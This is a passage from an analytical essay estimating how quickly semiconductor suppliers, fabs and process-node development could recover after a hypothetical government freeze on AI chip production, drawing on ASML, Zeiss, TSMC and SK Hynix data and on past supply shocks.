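Materials would have to come back first, since a restarted fab needs them for its test wafers. Wafers and many gases keep well, and their makers would still be supplying older fabs. Photoresist, however, usually spoils within about a year, so fabs couldn't rely on stocks from before the freeze. Older fabs also have no use for EUV photoresist, so its makers would have to restart production and show chipmakers that the new batches behaved like the old ones.

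Spare parts and service engineers would be the main constraint on fabs that had stood idle, since a chipmaker can't repair an EUV machine without ASML's help.

New machines would come last, because Zeiss can't finish its optics until its own suppliers deliver, and ASML can't assemble a machine without the optics. According to *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (2026), a single mirror takes several months to make. Zeiss tests the mirrors in vacuum chambers weighing more than 150 tonnes, measuring surface errors to fractions of a nanometre. Its plants at Oberkochen and Wetzlar are the only ones that make optics for EUV machines. ASML then takes about 22 weeks to assemble each machine and hopes to cut this to 15 or 16.

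In 2026 ASML's customers waited much longer for a machine than it took to build one. cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an* reported that more than a year passes between order and delivery. By September, EUV machines were nearly sold out through 2027, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. In October ASML said it was taking orders for 2028 and that some customers were asking about 2029 and 2030. After a machine arrives, heise online estimates that it takes more than a year for chips from a new production line to reach the shops. A chipmaker that ordered an EUV machine on the day a freeze ended might therefore sell chips from it two or three years later, even without a queue.

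Adding factory space takes longer still. Zeiss opened the first building of its Oberkochen expansion in 2026, four years after breaking ground (James 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). ASML began building a new plant in Eindhoven in September 2026 and expects the first phase to open in 2029.

In its annual report for 2025, ASML said that Zeiss SMT's capacity limited how many lithography machines it could make. But in October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor (Khaleej Times, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026). Zeiss may have caught up after several years of investment. A freeze could easily make Zeiss's optics the limit again, because they take so long to make and no other company makes them.

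Suppliers would also have to decide whether to believe the orders. When chips are scarce, customers order the same parts from several firms and cancel the extras later, and Rasgon thinks chip companies can barely see real demand. After a freeze, suppliers would also fear that governments might impose another one. Down payments would help, and ASML already requires sizeable ones. But a small sub-supplier two or three steps back in the supply chain would receive such money only if the companies in between passed it on.

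### Three supply shocks

On 4 July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, stopped production of an epoxy resin that chipmakers used in packaging. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes two figures for the plant's share of world supply, 60 percent and more than 90 percent. Within four weeks the average spot price of DRAM, the standard memory in computers, rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte. The average price for big computer makers with long-term contracts rose less, from $37 in May to $55.

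The industry identified plenty of alternative resins within a week, though repairing the plant took more than four months. The DRAM shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but an analyst quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law* blames other factors for its length and says a shortage was already developing before the fire. Speculators and worried buyers caused much of the price rise, and the same could happen after a freeze if chipmakers rushed to secure materials.

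In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began requiring an individual licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays). Each licence could take up to 90 days. Japanese companies dominated the supply of all three materials, but South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest memory makers, reported no halt in production. They used their stocks, bought from other countries and worked with Korean firms that could purify hydrogen fluoride. Japan approved the first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks but didn't lift the controls until March 2023.

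In October 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying the state-backed Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua without a licence, after accusations that Jinhua had stolen designs from the American memory maker Micron. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA pulled out their engineers within days, and Jinhua's Taiwanese technology partner, UMC, suspended the project. Jinhua had a new fab worth more than $5 billion and was preparing to start production, but it couldn't finish installing and tuning its machines. An American judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges in February 2024, but by then, more than five years after the halt, it had still not become a significant producer.

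| Shock | Effect on chips | How long the supply was disrupted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo fire, 1993 | DRAM spot prices more than doubled | Over 4 months | Substitutes found within a week |
| Japanese controls, 2019 | No major halt reported | About 5 weeks to the first photoresist licence; controls lasted over 3½ years | Stocks, other suppliers, then new licences |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Planned mass production failed to start | More than 5 years | None by early 2024 |

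The two materials shocks were short because suppliers elsewhere were still running. A worldwide freeze would remove that help for materials used only at the leading edge, such as EUV photoresist. Jinhua is a closer match for a fab whose toolmakers have dispersed their service teams, and it suggests that expensive machines are of little use without those teams. But Jinhua was a beginner with a disputed process, and its suppliers could not legally return. After a freeze, suppliers would be free to return and would be paid well to do so.

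### Copying the chain and waking it up

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives a much longer estimate of recovery: replicating the supply chain for advanced chips would probably take more than a decade, even for technologically advanced countries. The page is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives no calculation and describes its proposals as first drafts. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, gave a similar figure of "a decade or more", so the two estimates are not independent.

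For a newcomer, the estimate is reasonable and may be optimistic. ASML spent almost ten years on High NA, the EUV generation that prints finer patterns, before it delivered the first machine to full specification, and it started with Zeiss, thousands of suppliers and a working EUV machine. ASML says its latest light source, demonstrated in 2025, is the product of 25 years of engineering. A country starting without these would have to repeat a good part of that work, and do the same for photoresist, etching machines and hundreds of other products.

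An idle but intact supply chain would still have its designs and measuring chambers, and it could rehire most of its people. If ASML, Zeiss and the critical sub-suppliers stayed in business through a four-year full freeze, a reasonable guess is that materials would return within months and the first new EUV machine within one to two years. The machine estimate allows several months for the mirrors, about five for assembly, and the rest for rehiring staff and checking parts that nobody has made for years. EUV machine output might take two to four years to return to its old rate.

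If governments had scrapped the lithography machines and Zeiss's equipment, recovery would take longer than the few years an intact chain would need, but less time than a newcomer would need. Former staff would still know how to rebuild the equipment, but they would first have to make the instruments that check the mirrors. Zeiss, running at full strength, took four years to open the first building of its Oberkochen expansion. A rebuilt chain would need roughly that long before its first mirror and another year or two before its first EUV machine, so five to eight years is a more plausible range. If the staff had also retired or scattered, the decade estimated for a newcomer would be a fair estimate for everyone.

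## The fabs that were not built during the freeze

Even if suppliers, engineers and idle fabs all recovered fully, the industry would make only as many chips as it did when the freeze began. Without the freeze, chipmakers would have spent those years building more fabs. To catch up with the trend they would otherwise have followed, they would have to build the missing fabs in addition to the ones they would be adding anyway.

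They would be missing wafer fabs for processors, memory lines and packaging plants, and an AI processor needs all three.

### What three years of growth would have added

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that each chip counts as the number of H100s (Nvidia's most common AI processor in 2023 and 2024) needed to match its peak speed. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

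After three years at that rate, the industry would sell about 16 times as much computing power per quarter as at the start. Only part of the increase would come from extra factories. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading machines gained computing power at almost the same rate, and that this came from a 1.6-fold yearly increase in the number of chips and an equal improvement in the performance of each chip. Applied to the whole market, that gives

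$$2.5^3 \approx 16 \approx \underbrace{1.6^3}_{\text{more chips}} \times \underbrace{1.6^3}_{\text{better chips}}$$

Each factor on the right is about 4. If governments held AI chip output flat for three years, the industry would need four times its old capacity to make as many chips as the trend implies. The other factor of 4 depends on designers and process researchers, who could keep working through an output-only freeze.

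Four is probably too low for memory, because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the H200's 141, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Some of the improvement in newer chips comes from using more silicon, which takes more factories to make.

TrendForce projects that TSMC's main packaging line for AI chips will reach 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Quadrupling that over the next three years would bring it to roughly 500,000. A three-year freeze that prevented this growth would leave TSMC about 375,000 wafers a month short, three times its capacity when the freeze began.

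In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. They could therefore get more processor wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new fab. They are running out of wafers to bid for. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* relays estimates from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. A fourfold increase from 60 percent would require nearly two and a half times all existing N3 capacity. Taking every N3 wafer would give AI companies only 1.7 times what they had.

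TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), and the memory maker SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won, or $30 billion, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. At those rates, the two companies would invest about $275 billion over three years. Some of that pays for research, upgrades and plants that don't serve AI, and that part could continue under a freeze on AI chips alone.

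The fourfold gap also assumes that the boom would have continued for three more years, which is doubtful. Quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 before growth settled at 2.5-fold, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the shortage of factories is already holding back growth. Power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January that his company's wafer supply was the bottleneck.

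If fab construction would have limited growth in chip numbers to 30 percent a year without a freeze, the industry would need 2.2 times its old capacity after three years, rather than four times. The more the chip shortage would have slowed growth anyway, the less a freeze reduces that growth.

### From decision to full output

CNAS says that a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. The time depends heavily on the location and what is already there.

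Taiwan builds fabs the fastest. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3nm fab in Tainan and expected volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (NOWnews, 2026). TSMC already runs fabs in Tainan, so it has suppliers and experienced staff nearby, and it may have prepared the site before the announcement.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona took more than twice as long. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and broke ground in 2021, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, but volume production began only in late 2024 or 2025. According to the title of a Semiconductor Digest article that CNAS cites, building a fab in the United States takes "twice as long" and costs "twice as much" as in Taiwan. The doubled cost presumably applies to the building, since ASML doesn't charge twice as much for machines it ships to the United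 States.

SK Hynix is building packaging plants in South Korea and the United States. It planned to start work on a $13 billion plant in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027, about 20 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Its smaller plant in Indiana, which costs more than $4 billion, is scheduled to take about three years from groundbreaking to volume production. The company broke ground in August 2026, expects to open the clean room in the second half of 2028 and plans volume production for the third quarter of 2029, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

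Memory wafer fabs take longer to build than packaging plants. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, says that adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years. He says it takes just as long outside South Korea, but that the infrastructure already in South Korea allows a much faster response, according to TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026). These claims are consistent only if the four to five years include securing a site, power and water, which an established campus already has.

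Chipmakers start volume production with a few lines and install the remaining tools in stages, so a fab reaches full output later. TSMC began making 2nm chips in volume in late 2025 and expects to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027, Observer reports. The table adds a year for a single fab to reach full output, which is a guess.

| Place | Example | Decision to first volume output | To full output | Cost |
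|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's extra 3nm fab in Tainan | 15 to 20 months (planned) | About 2½ years | Around $20 billion |
| South Korea | New memory wafer capacity | 4 to 5 years (Chey) | 5 to 6 years | Around $25 billion |
| United States | TSMC's first Arizona fab | 4 to 5 years | 5 to 6 years | Up to $27 billion |

The costs are approximate. The Taiwanese figure is the 2017 estimate for a TSMC fab that *Slowing Moore's Law* cites, and a fab for a newer process would cost more. The Korean figure is the 35.2 trillion won that, according to Reuters, SK Hynix's board approved in August 2026 for the second phase of its fab construction. The American figure is $165 billion, TSMC's planned investment in Arizona when CNAS wrote, divided by six fabs. This is an upper limit on the average cost per fab, because the investment also covers packaging plants.

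### What a finished shell saves

A government that wanted a quicker rebound could let companies put up fab buildings during the freeze without installing tools. Intel did something similar by accident with Fab 42 in Arizona. It began the fab in 2011, expecting to spend more than $10 billion, and stopped in January 2014 after about $1 billion of construction, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. In 2017 Intel said it would finish the fab in three to four years for about $7 billion more. Fab 42 began making chips in 2020.

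The work Intel had finished by 2014 cost about a tenth of the original budget. Most of the rest would have gone on tools, which a freeze would probably forbid. Building shells during a freeze would therefore be a cheap way to prepare, and it would let owners finish some of the slowest work early. The same is true of power lines, water treatment and permits, which cannot produce chips by themselves.

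Finishing Fab 42 took Intel about three years, though, roughly what a company might need to build a fab on bare ground. But Intel had halted the work because it didn't need the capacity, and by 2017 it wanted the building for a newer process than the one it had planned. TSMC's second Arizona fab is a better guide to what a company in a hurry can do. The building was complete in October 2026, workers were moving in the tools, and TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. A finished shell might therefore begin volume production in about a year if its tools are ready to ship.

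A chipmaker that ordered an EUV machine on the first day after a freeze could wait two years or more for chips from it. Having an empty fab building ready would save time only if the building would have taken longer to construct than the machines took to arrive and start producing chips. It probably wouldn't save time in Taiwan, but it might save a couple of years in Arizona.

The governments that imposed the freeze might also not want shells built. An empty fab that needs only tools is a step towards the spare factory capacity that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent.

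### The memory industry's own pause

The memory industry recently stopped expanding for a couple of years. During the pandemic, customers who feared shortages ordered the same chips from several suppliers. Manufacturers expanded to meet the orders, and when the extra orders disappeared they had too much capacity and heavy losses. According to CNAS, the memory companies cut investment in new fabs in 2023 and 2024. Capital spending by TSMC and the main memory makers was lower in both years than in 2022.

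They made the cuts just as demand for AI chips took off. Epoch AI's component data show that HBM became the bottleneck during 2025, and in the second half of the year the four largest American designers bought nearly all of it. CNAS reports that prices for some types of DRAM rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. By March 2026 Chey put the shortfall in wafer supply at more than 20 percent of demand. The shortage appeared about two years after the cuts began, roughly the time it takes to build a new plant.

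The plants that might end the shortage will open later still. SK Hynix expects a new fab campus in South Korea to begin production in February 2027, according to 财联社's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Samsung's next large memory fab, P5 at Pyeongtaek, should open by 2028, and Micron, the third large memory maker, doesn't expect output from a new HBM plant in Hiroshima before 2028. Most of the new capacity will therefore arrive four to five years after the companies began cutting, even though they stayed in business and kept their suppliers.

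SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in August 2026 that he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, and the company repeated the forecast in October. Memory makers benefit when customers believe supply will stay scarce, and SK Hynix had listed its shares in New York that July. The bank UBS is more cautious and expects DRAM to stay short until at least the second quarter of 2028, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices*. But customers are committing money on the expectation of a longer shortage, since long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

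CNAS blames the shortage on both the cuts and AI demand but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. If supply is 20 percent below demand, closing the gap takes 25 percent more wafers. Suppose wafer capacity would have grown 10 percent a year in 2023 and 2024, and the cuts removed all of that growth. Without the cuts, capacity would have been 21 percent higher, enough to close most of the gap. With growth of 5 percent a year, it would have been about 10 percent higher, enough to close less than half. These growth rates are assumptions, and the new plants might have opened late.

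However, the cuts can't explain a shortage that lasts until 2030. A gap left by two lost years should shrink when the delayed plants open in 2027 and 2028. If it doesn't, the cause is demand growing faster than new plants can meet it. HBM uses far more wafers per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, and AI now accounts for most DRAM demand. Progress in fitting more data into the same area of silicon has also slowed, with little gain over the past decade.

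The cuts were probably a major cause of the 2026 shortage, while AI demand would be the main cause of one in 2030. Without the AI boom, the companies would probably have been right to cut. The effect of not building plants during a freeze could likewise depend on later demand. The missing plants would matter little if AI companies wanted far fewer chips afterwards, but the shortage could last longer than the freeze itself if they returned with several years of unmet demand.

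### Why companies don't build faster

In a boom, money is not the main obstacle to building fabs. SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twice what it planned to spend on capacity in the whole year. It planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, two and a half times its minimum capacity budget, though much of that money came from a one-off gain on its stake in another memory maker. But after a full freeze, a company with no sales for three years would have to borrow or ask customers to pay for new fabs.

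CNAS names clean rooms as a main reason output responds so slowly. They take years to build, and their air must be cleaner than a hospital operating theatre's. Kwak says SK Hynix looks for sites with enough land, electricity, water and skilled workers at a competitive cost. Few places have all four, which helps explain why TSMC puts 13 of its nearly 20 planned plants in Taiwan. Specialist builders would also have no new chip plants to work on during a freeze, so they would have to hire and train crews again before starting several at once.

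Chipmakers also wait for proof that customers can use the chips. NOWnews reports that TSMC has sent teams to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on data centres and whether they have enough power. If a freeze included a pause in AI training, data centre construction would probably slow too, and chipmakers could at first find little demand for capacity they had rushed to build.

Past gluts have made all of them cautious. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and three today, after repeated cycles of overbuilding. Wei has said that expanding carelessly for AI would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". To protect itself, TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Investors are nervous too. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their peak earlier in the year, despite record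 profits.

Chipmakers, like their suppliers, would fear another freeze. A fab needs many years of sales to repay its cost, and an owner who expected a second ban after five years would build much less. Customers could take on some of the risk. Large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix lines and the EUV machines inside them, according to Epoch AI. Governments could guarantee purchases or promise compensation, though a government that still worried about AI would have little reason to do so.

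Meanwhile, companies would get what extra output they could from existing plants. TSMC is converting some 5nm tools to 3nm production, delaying maintenance on its 3nm lines to run them above planned capacity, and sending some 3nm process steps to other fabs. SemiAnalysis calculates that redirecting a quarter of the 3nm wafers that go to smartphones would make about 700,000 extra Rubin processors. Such measures can be quick because they need no new construction, but each can raise output only once.

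### The fastest growth on record

Growth after a freeze would depend on the slowest of the three kinds of plant, and they have expanded at very different speeds.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Since 2024 | 150% |
| Number of chips in leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 60% |
| Advanced packaging capacity | Roughly 2023 to early 2025 | Over 100% |
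| TSMC's packaging capacity for AI chips | End of 2025 to end of 2026 (projected) | 60 to 75% |
| South Korea's memory capacity | Next five years (planned) | 15% |

Packaging has grown fastest. Nvidia's chief executive said in early 2025 that capacity had quadrupled in under two years, but the industry started from a small base and packaging plants are simpler than wafer fabs. South Korea plans to double memory capacity within five years, with 400 trillion won each from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to TechCentral. Despite the large investment, that is growth of only 15 percent a year. HBM can grow faster than that for a while if memory makers take wafers from ordinary DRAM, which would leave less memory for phones and computers.

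Sixty percent a year is therefore a reasonable ceiling for growth in the number of AI chips. The industry sustained that rate for about five years, partly by taking wafers from other customers. If a freeze applied only to AI chips, phone makers would take over the unused wafer capacity, and AI companies could outbid them for it afterward. For a year or two after the freeze, output might even grow faster than 60 percent annually, until AI companies again held most of the advanced wafers. After that, growth would require new fabs and tools, and the supply of tools alone would probably limit it to the 30 to 50 percent a year estimated earlier.

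Those rates are far below what a full recovery would need if the boom continued. Suppose the number of chips would have kept growing 60 percent a year, but a freeze held it flat for three years. To return to trend six years after the freeze ended, chipmakers would have to double output every year. No part of the chip industry in the table has done that for more than about two years.

If the trend without a freeze were 60 percent growth a year, an industry growing at that rate afterward would stay three years behind. It could catch up only if the trend would have slowed, which seems likely because AI companies were running out of phone wafers to take before any freeze began. If new fabs would have limited growth to 30 percent a year, an industry growing 50 percent a year after the freeze would gain on the trend, though the missing fabs would still take years to replace.

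## Node progress: what research can do without full-scale production

Building the missing fabs would restore only the number of chips. AI computing power has also grown because each chip improved, partly through new process nodes. A foundry starts developing a node years before it sells chips made on it, so a freeze that stopped mass production but let this research continue might end with several new nodes ready for use. How ready they would be depends on how much of a node's development happens only after a fab begins running it at full scale.

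### From laboratory device to volume production

A node starts with a few experimental transistors in a laboratory. This stage has no fixed length. In 2017, IBM, working with Samsung and GlobalFoundries, demonstrated stacked nanosheets, a design in which the channel consists of several thin sheets of silicon with the gate wrapped around each one. Samsung put its own version into production in 2022, and TSMC followed with N2 at the end of 2025.

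Once a foundry has chosen a transistor and set its targets for size, speed and power, engineers develop the whole process on a pilot line, a small set of production machines. They repeatedly make test chips, usually blocks of memory, because faults are easy to locate in a grid of identical cells. They also write a process design kit, the rules and software models that customers need to design chips for the node.

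Risk production comes next. The foundry makes customers' chips before the process has passed all its tests, and the customers accept that some wafers will be worthless. Volume production usually follows about a year later.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, the successor to N2, build capacity for it and raise output. The typical stage lengths below are approximate, but the last three add up to his total.

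| Stage | Typical length | Progress of A14 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory device | 5 to 10 years or more | Nanosheets demonstrated in 2017 |
| Development and pilot line | 3 to 4 years | Test chips in 2026, design kit ready for customers in November 2026 |
| Risk production | About 1 year | Planned from the second half of 2027 |
| Rise to full volume and mature yield | 1 to 2 years | Planned from the second half of 2028 |

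The A14 dates come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). Pilot production has begun at two sites in Taiwan, according to 24 Канал's *TSMC вже випробовує чипи майбутнього за технологією 1,4 нанометра*, a Ukrainian report that relays the Taiwanese press.

The pilot line leaves many defects to eliminate. In July 2026 TSMC reported that nearly 90 percent of its 256-megabit A14 test memories worked. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* gives A14's memory density as about 48 megabits per square millimetre, so the array covers only about 0.05 square centimetres. If defects land at random, a 90 percent yield on that area implies about two fatal defects per square centimetre. At that density, about one phone chip in seven would work, and practically no AI processor of 8 square centimetres would. N7 had 0.09 defects per square centimetre three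 quarters after its volume production began, so A14 may still have to eliminate about 95 percent of its defects. TSMC has about two years to do much of that before volume production starts.

### The roadmap in late 2026

TSMC has published its plans as far as 2029, and a few dates beyond that.

| Technology | What changes | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | First TSMC node with nanosheet transistors | Since the last quarter of 2025 |
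| A16 | Power wiring moves to the back of the wafer | 2027 |
| A14 | Second generation of nanosheets, a full new node | Second half of 2028 |
| A13 | A14 shrunk slightly | Second half of 2029 |
| A12 | A14 with power wiring on the back | 2029 |
| First node with high-aperture EUV | Finer printing | 2030 |
| High-aperture EUV with larger masks | Larger exposures | By 2033 |

Schedules slip even without a freeze. TSMC delayed A16 from 2026 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026). A16 will be TSMC's first node with power wiring on the back of the wafer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). This leaves more room on the front for signal wires. A12 is A14 with its power wiring moved to the back in the same way, and TSMC (2026) is aiming it at AI and other high-performance computing.

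A14 is the largest step on the list. TSMC says it will run 10 to 15 percent faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, and fit nearly 20 percent more into the same area. A13 is a much smaller step. It prints the A14 pattern at 97 percent of its original length and width, which reduces the area by about 6 percent.

High-aperture EUV, or High NA, gets its finer lines from larger optics. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is roughly

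$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, 13.5 nanometres for EUV, $NA$ is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k_1$ is a factor that depends on the process. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 takes the limit from about 13 nanometres to about 8. Each machine costs around $400 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026), and TSMC so far uses them only for research. Wei blamed the cost. Intel wants to adopt them earlier, for a node it calls 14A.

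High-NA machines also print only half as large an area per exposure, so the biggest AI processors would need two precisely joined exposures. Larger masks, the plates that carry the pattern, would remove the join. In September 2026, TSMC and ASML announced a joint effort to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, with a pilot line by 2031 (TSMC, 2026). Mask makers and other suppliers would also have to invest, so a freeze that left them without orders would probably delay the pilot line even if TSMC's own researchers carried on.

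Chipmakers eventually want to stack the two types of transistor used in logic circuits instead of placing them side by side. TSMC has presented simple working circuits of this kind at research conferences, but production is unlikely before the 2030s. The stacking that TSMC plans for 2029 is different because it joins two finished A14 chips.

### Several nodes in waiting

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on regulating chip fabs, describes two ways to end progress in chips. If all research stopped, factories could still save some money by improving their existing processes, but the gains would soon run out. If research continued but every fab disappeared, it argues, the new knowledge would be "sterile", because people could make chips only by hand in small, expensive batches.

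A full freeze resembles the essay's first case, except that production also stops. An output-only freeze is much milder than the essay's second case, because the fabs survive and researchers keep their pilot lines. The essay separates research from factories more cleanly than a real chipmaker can. A pilot line is itself a small fab, so if governments destroyed every fab, process research would be limited to laboratory devices.

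Suppose governments stop all volume production of leading-edge chips at the start of 2028 and allow it again at the start of 2032, while the pilot lines keep running. If researchers kept to TSMC's schedule, A14, A13, A12 and the first High-NA node would all have been developed by then. A foundry could skip the older ones and refit its fabs for the newest. If it needed a year or so to reach volume production, that node would arrive in 2033 instead of 2030. The following node, due perhaps in 2032 or 2033, would be late only if the research had slipped.

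Researchers could also skip approaches that had already failed, whereas pioneers spend years finding out which transistors and materials can work at all. Anyone developing a process in 2032 would already know that nanosheets and back-side power were practical, because fabs would have been making both before the freeze.

Recent nodes give the argument some support. N2's yield has improved faster than N3's did (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges*, 2026), and A14 is developing faster than N2 did at the same stage (Shilov, *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, 2026). Both claims come from TSMC. They could mean that TSMC now solves more problems on pilot lines before production starts, or that it applied lessons from producing N3 and N2 in volume to the next node. An output-only freeze would remove only the second source of improvement.

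### What a pilot line misses

Volume production exposes faults that are too rare to study on a small line. If a fault ruins one wafer in every thousand, and engineers need to see it ten times to trace it to a particular machine or batch of chemicals, they need about 10,000 wafers. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month produces that many in six days, while a pilot line processing 2,000 a month needs five months. Faults this rare matter because a hundred of them together would ruin nearly a tenth of all wafers.

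A pilot line would find the common faults, which cause most of the yield loss, but miss many of the rare ones. It also has only one or two machines of each type, so engineers can't practise making dozens of them behave alike, as they must in a large fab.

Customers also help develop a node by sending in trial designs long before production. These designs contain shapes and combinations that the foundry's test chips don't. Wei said in October 2026 that more customers were working on A14 than had worked on N2 at the same stage. During a freeze, few companies would pay a design team to prepare a chip they might not be able to sell for years.

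Engineers would learn more from a larger pilot line, but it could also make a lot of AI chips. At 60 large processors per wafer, a line processing 2,000 wafers a month would make about 1.4 million a year. Even if only a fifth worked, that would be nearly 290,000. To prevent this, governments would have to cap the size of pilot lines, have inspectors watch the wafers being scrapped, or allow only test patterns that compute nothing useful. All three are feasible, but test patterns would leave engineers with no experience of the faults specific to large AI chips.

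For these reasons, the nodes available at the end of an output-only freeze would be less complete than a roadmap suggests. They might resemble A14 as it will be when risk production starts. A foundry would then need the usual year or so to reach volume production and one or two more to reach a good yield on large chips, and it would be learning the production lessons of several nodes at once.

If the freeze covered only AI chips, orders from phone makers would provide the missing volume and remove most of this difficulty, but funding would be a bigger problem.

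### Who pays for the next node

A new node at first loses money, or at least earns less than older ones. TSMC expected the launch of N2 to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, which is $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion on its forecast revenue for the third quarter. N2 brought in 8 percent of sales that quarter, up from 3 percent in the previous one, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). N3, N5 and N7 together earned 74 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, so the older nodes were financially supporting the new one.

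Research is cheap by comparison. TSMC's operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, were 7.8 percent of its $40.2 billion revenue in the second quarter, so research costs at most about $12.5 billion a year. TSMC held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough to cover that for nearly nine years without revenue, although it would also have to pay for idle fabs, wages and debts.

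The capital for a new node's factories is much harder to find. TSMC invested $15.7 billion in the same quarter. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, made up 66 percent of revenue, and everything else brought in about $13.7 billion. In the worst case, a freeze on AI chips would remove the whole category, which also includes ordinary processors. TSMC could still afford its researchers, but it could not keep building at its 2026 pace without spending more than it took in.

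TSMC's competitors are less able to keep funding research during a freeze. Intel's foundry business lost more than $13 billion in 2024 and depends on the rest of the company to cover its losses. Under a long output-only freeze, TSMC might well keep its full research programme while a weaker firm gave up, and TSMC would then have less reason to hurry.

Customers might also want new nodes less than they used to. The cost of a transistor fell steadily until about 2012 and then levelled off, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), so a new node no longer makes the same chip much cheaper. Companies that run AI data centres still want new nodes for the power savings, because electricity limits how many chips they can use. If a pause in AI training also applied to these companies, the next node would lose its most eager buyers.

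### When research stops as well

A full freeze leaves no nodes in waiting, and the research becomes harder with every step. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth in the number of transistors per chip with the research that companies paid for. They treated progress as a product:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

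Transistor counts kept growing about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so it measures effort, not headcount.

Their result suggests that a stopped industry doesn't return to its trend by itself. Suppose that each year's worth of progress takes 7 percent more research than the one before, and that the difficulty depends on how far the technology has come, not on the date. To return to trend within four years after a four-year full freeze, the industry would have to make eight years of progress in that time. That would take almost 1.8 times the research it would have done in those four years without a freeze.

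The table applies the same assumption to three levels of research during a four-year freeze. In each case, research returns to its trend level on the day the freeze ends.

| Research during the freeze | Research delay when it ends | Research delay four years later |
|---|---|---|
| At trend level | 0 years | 0 years |
| At half of trend level | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| None | 4 years | 2.9 years |

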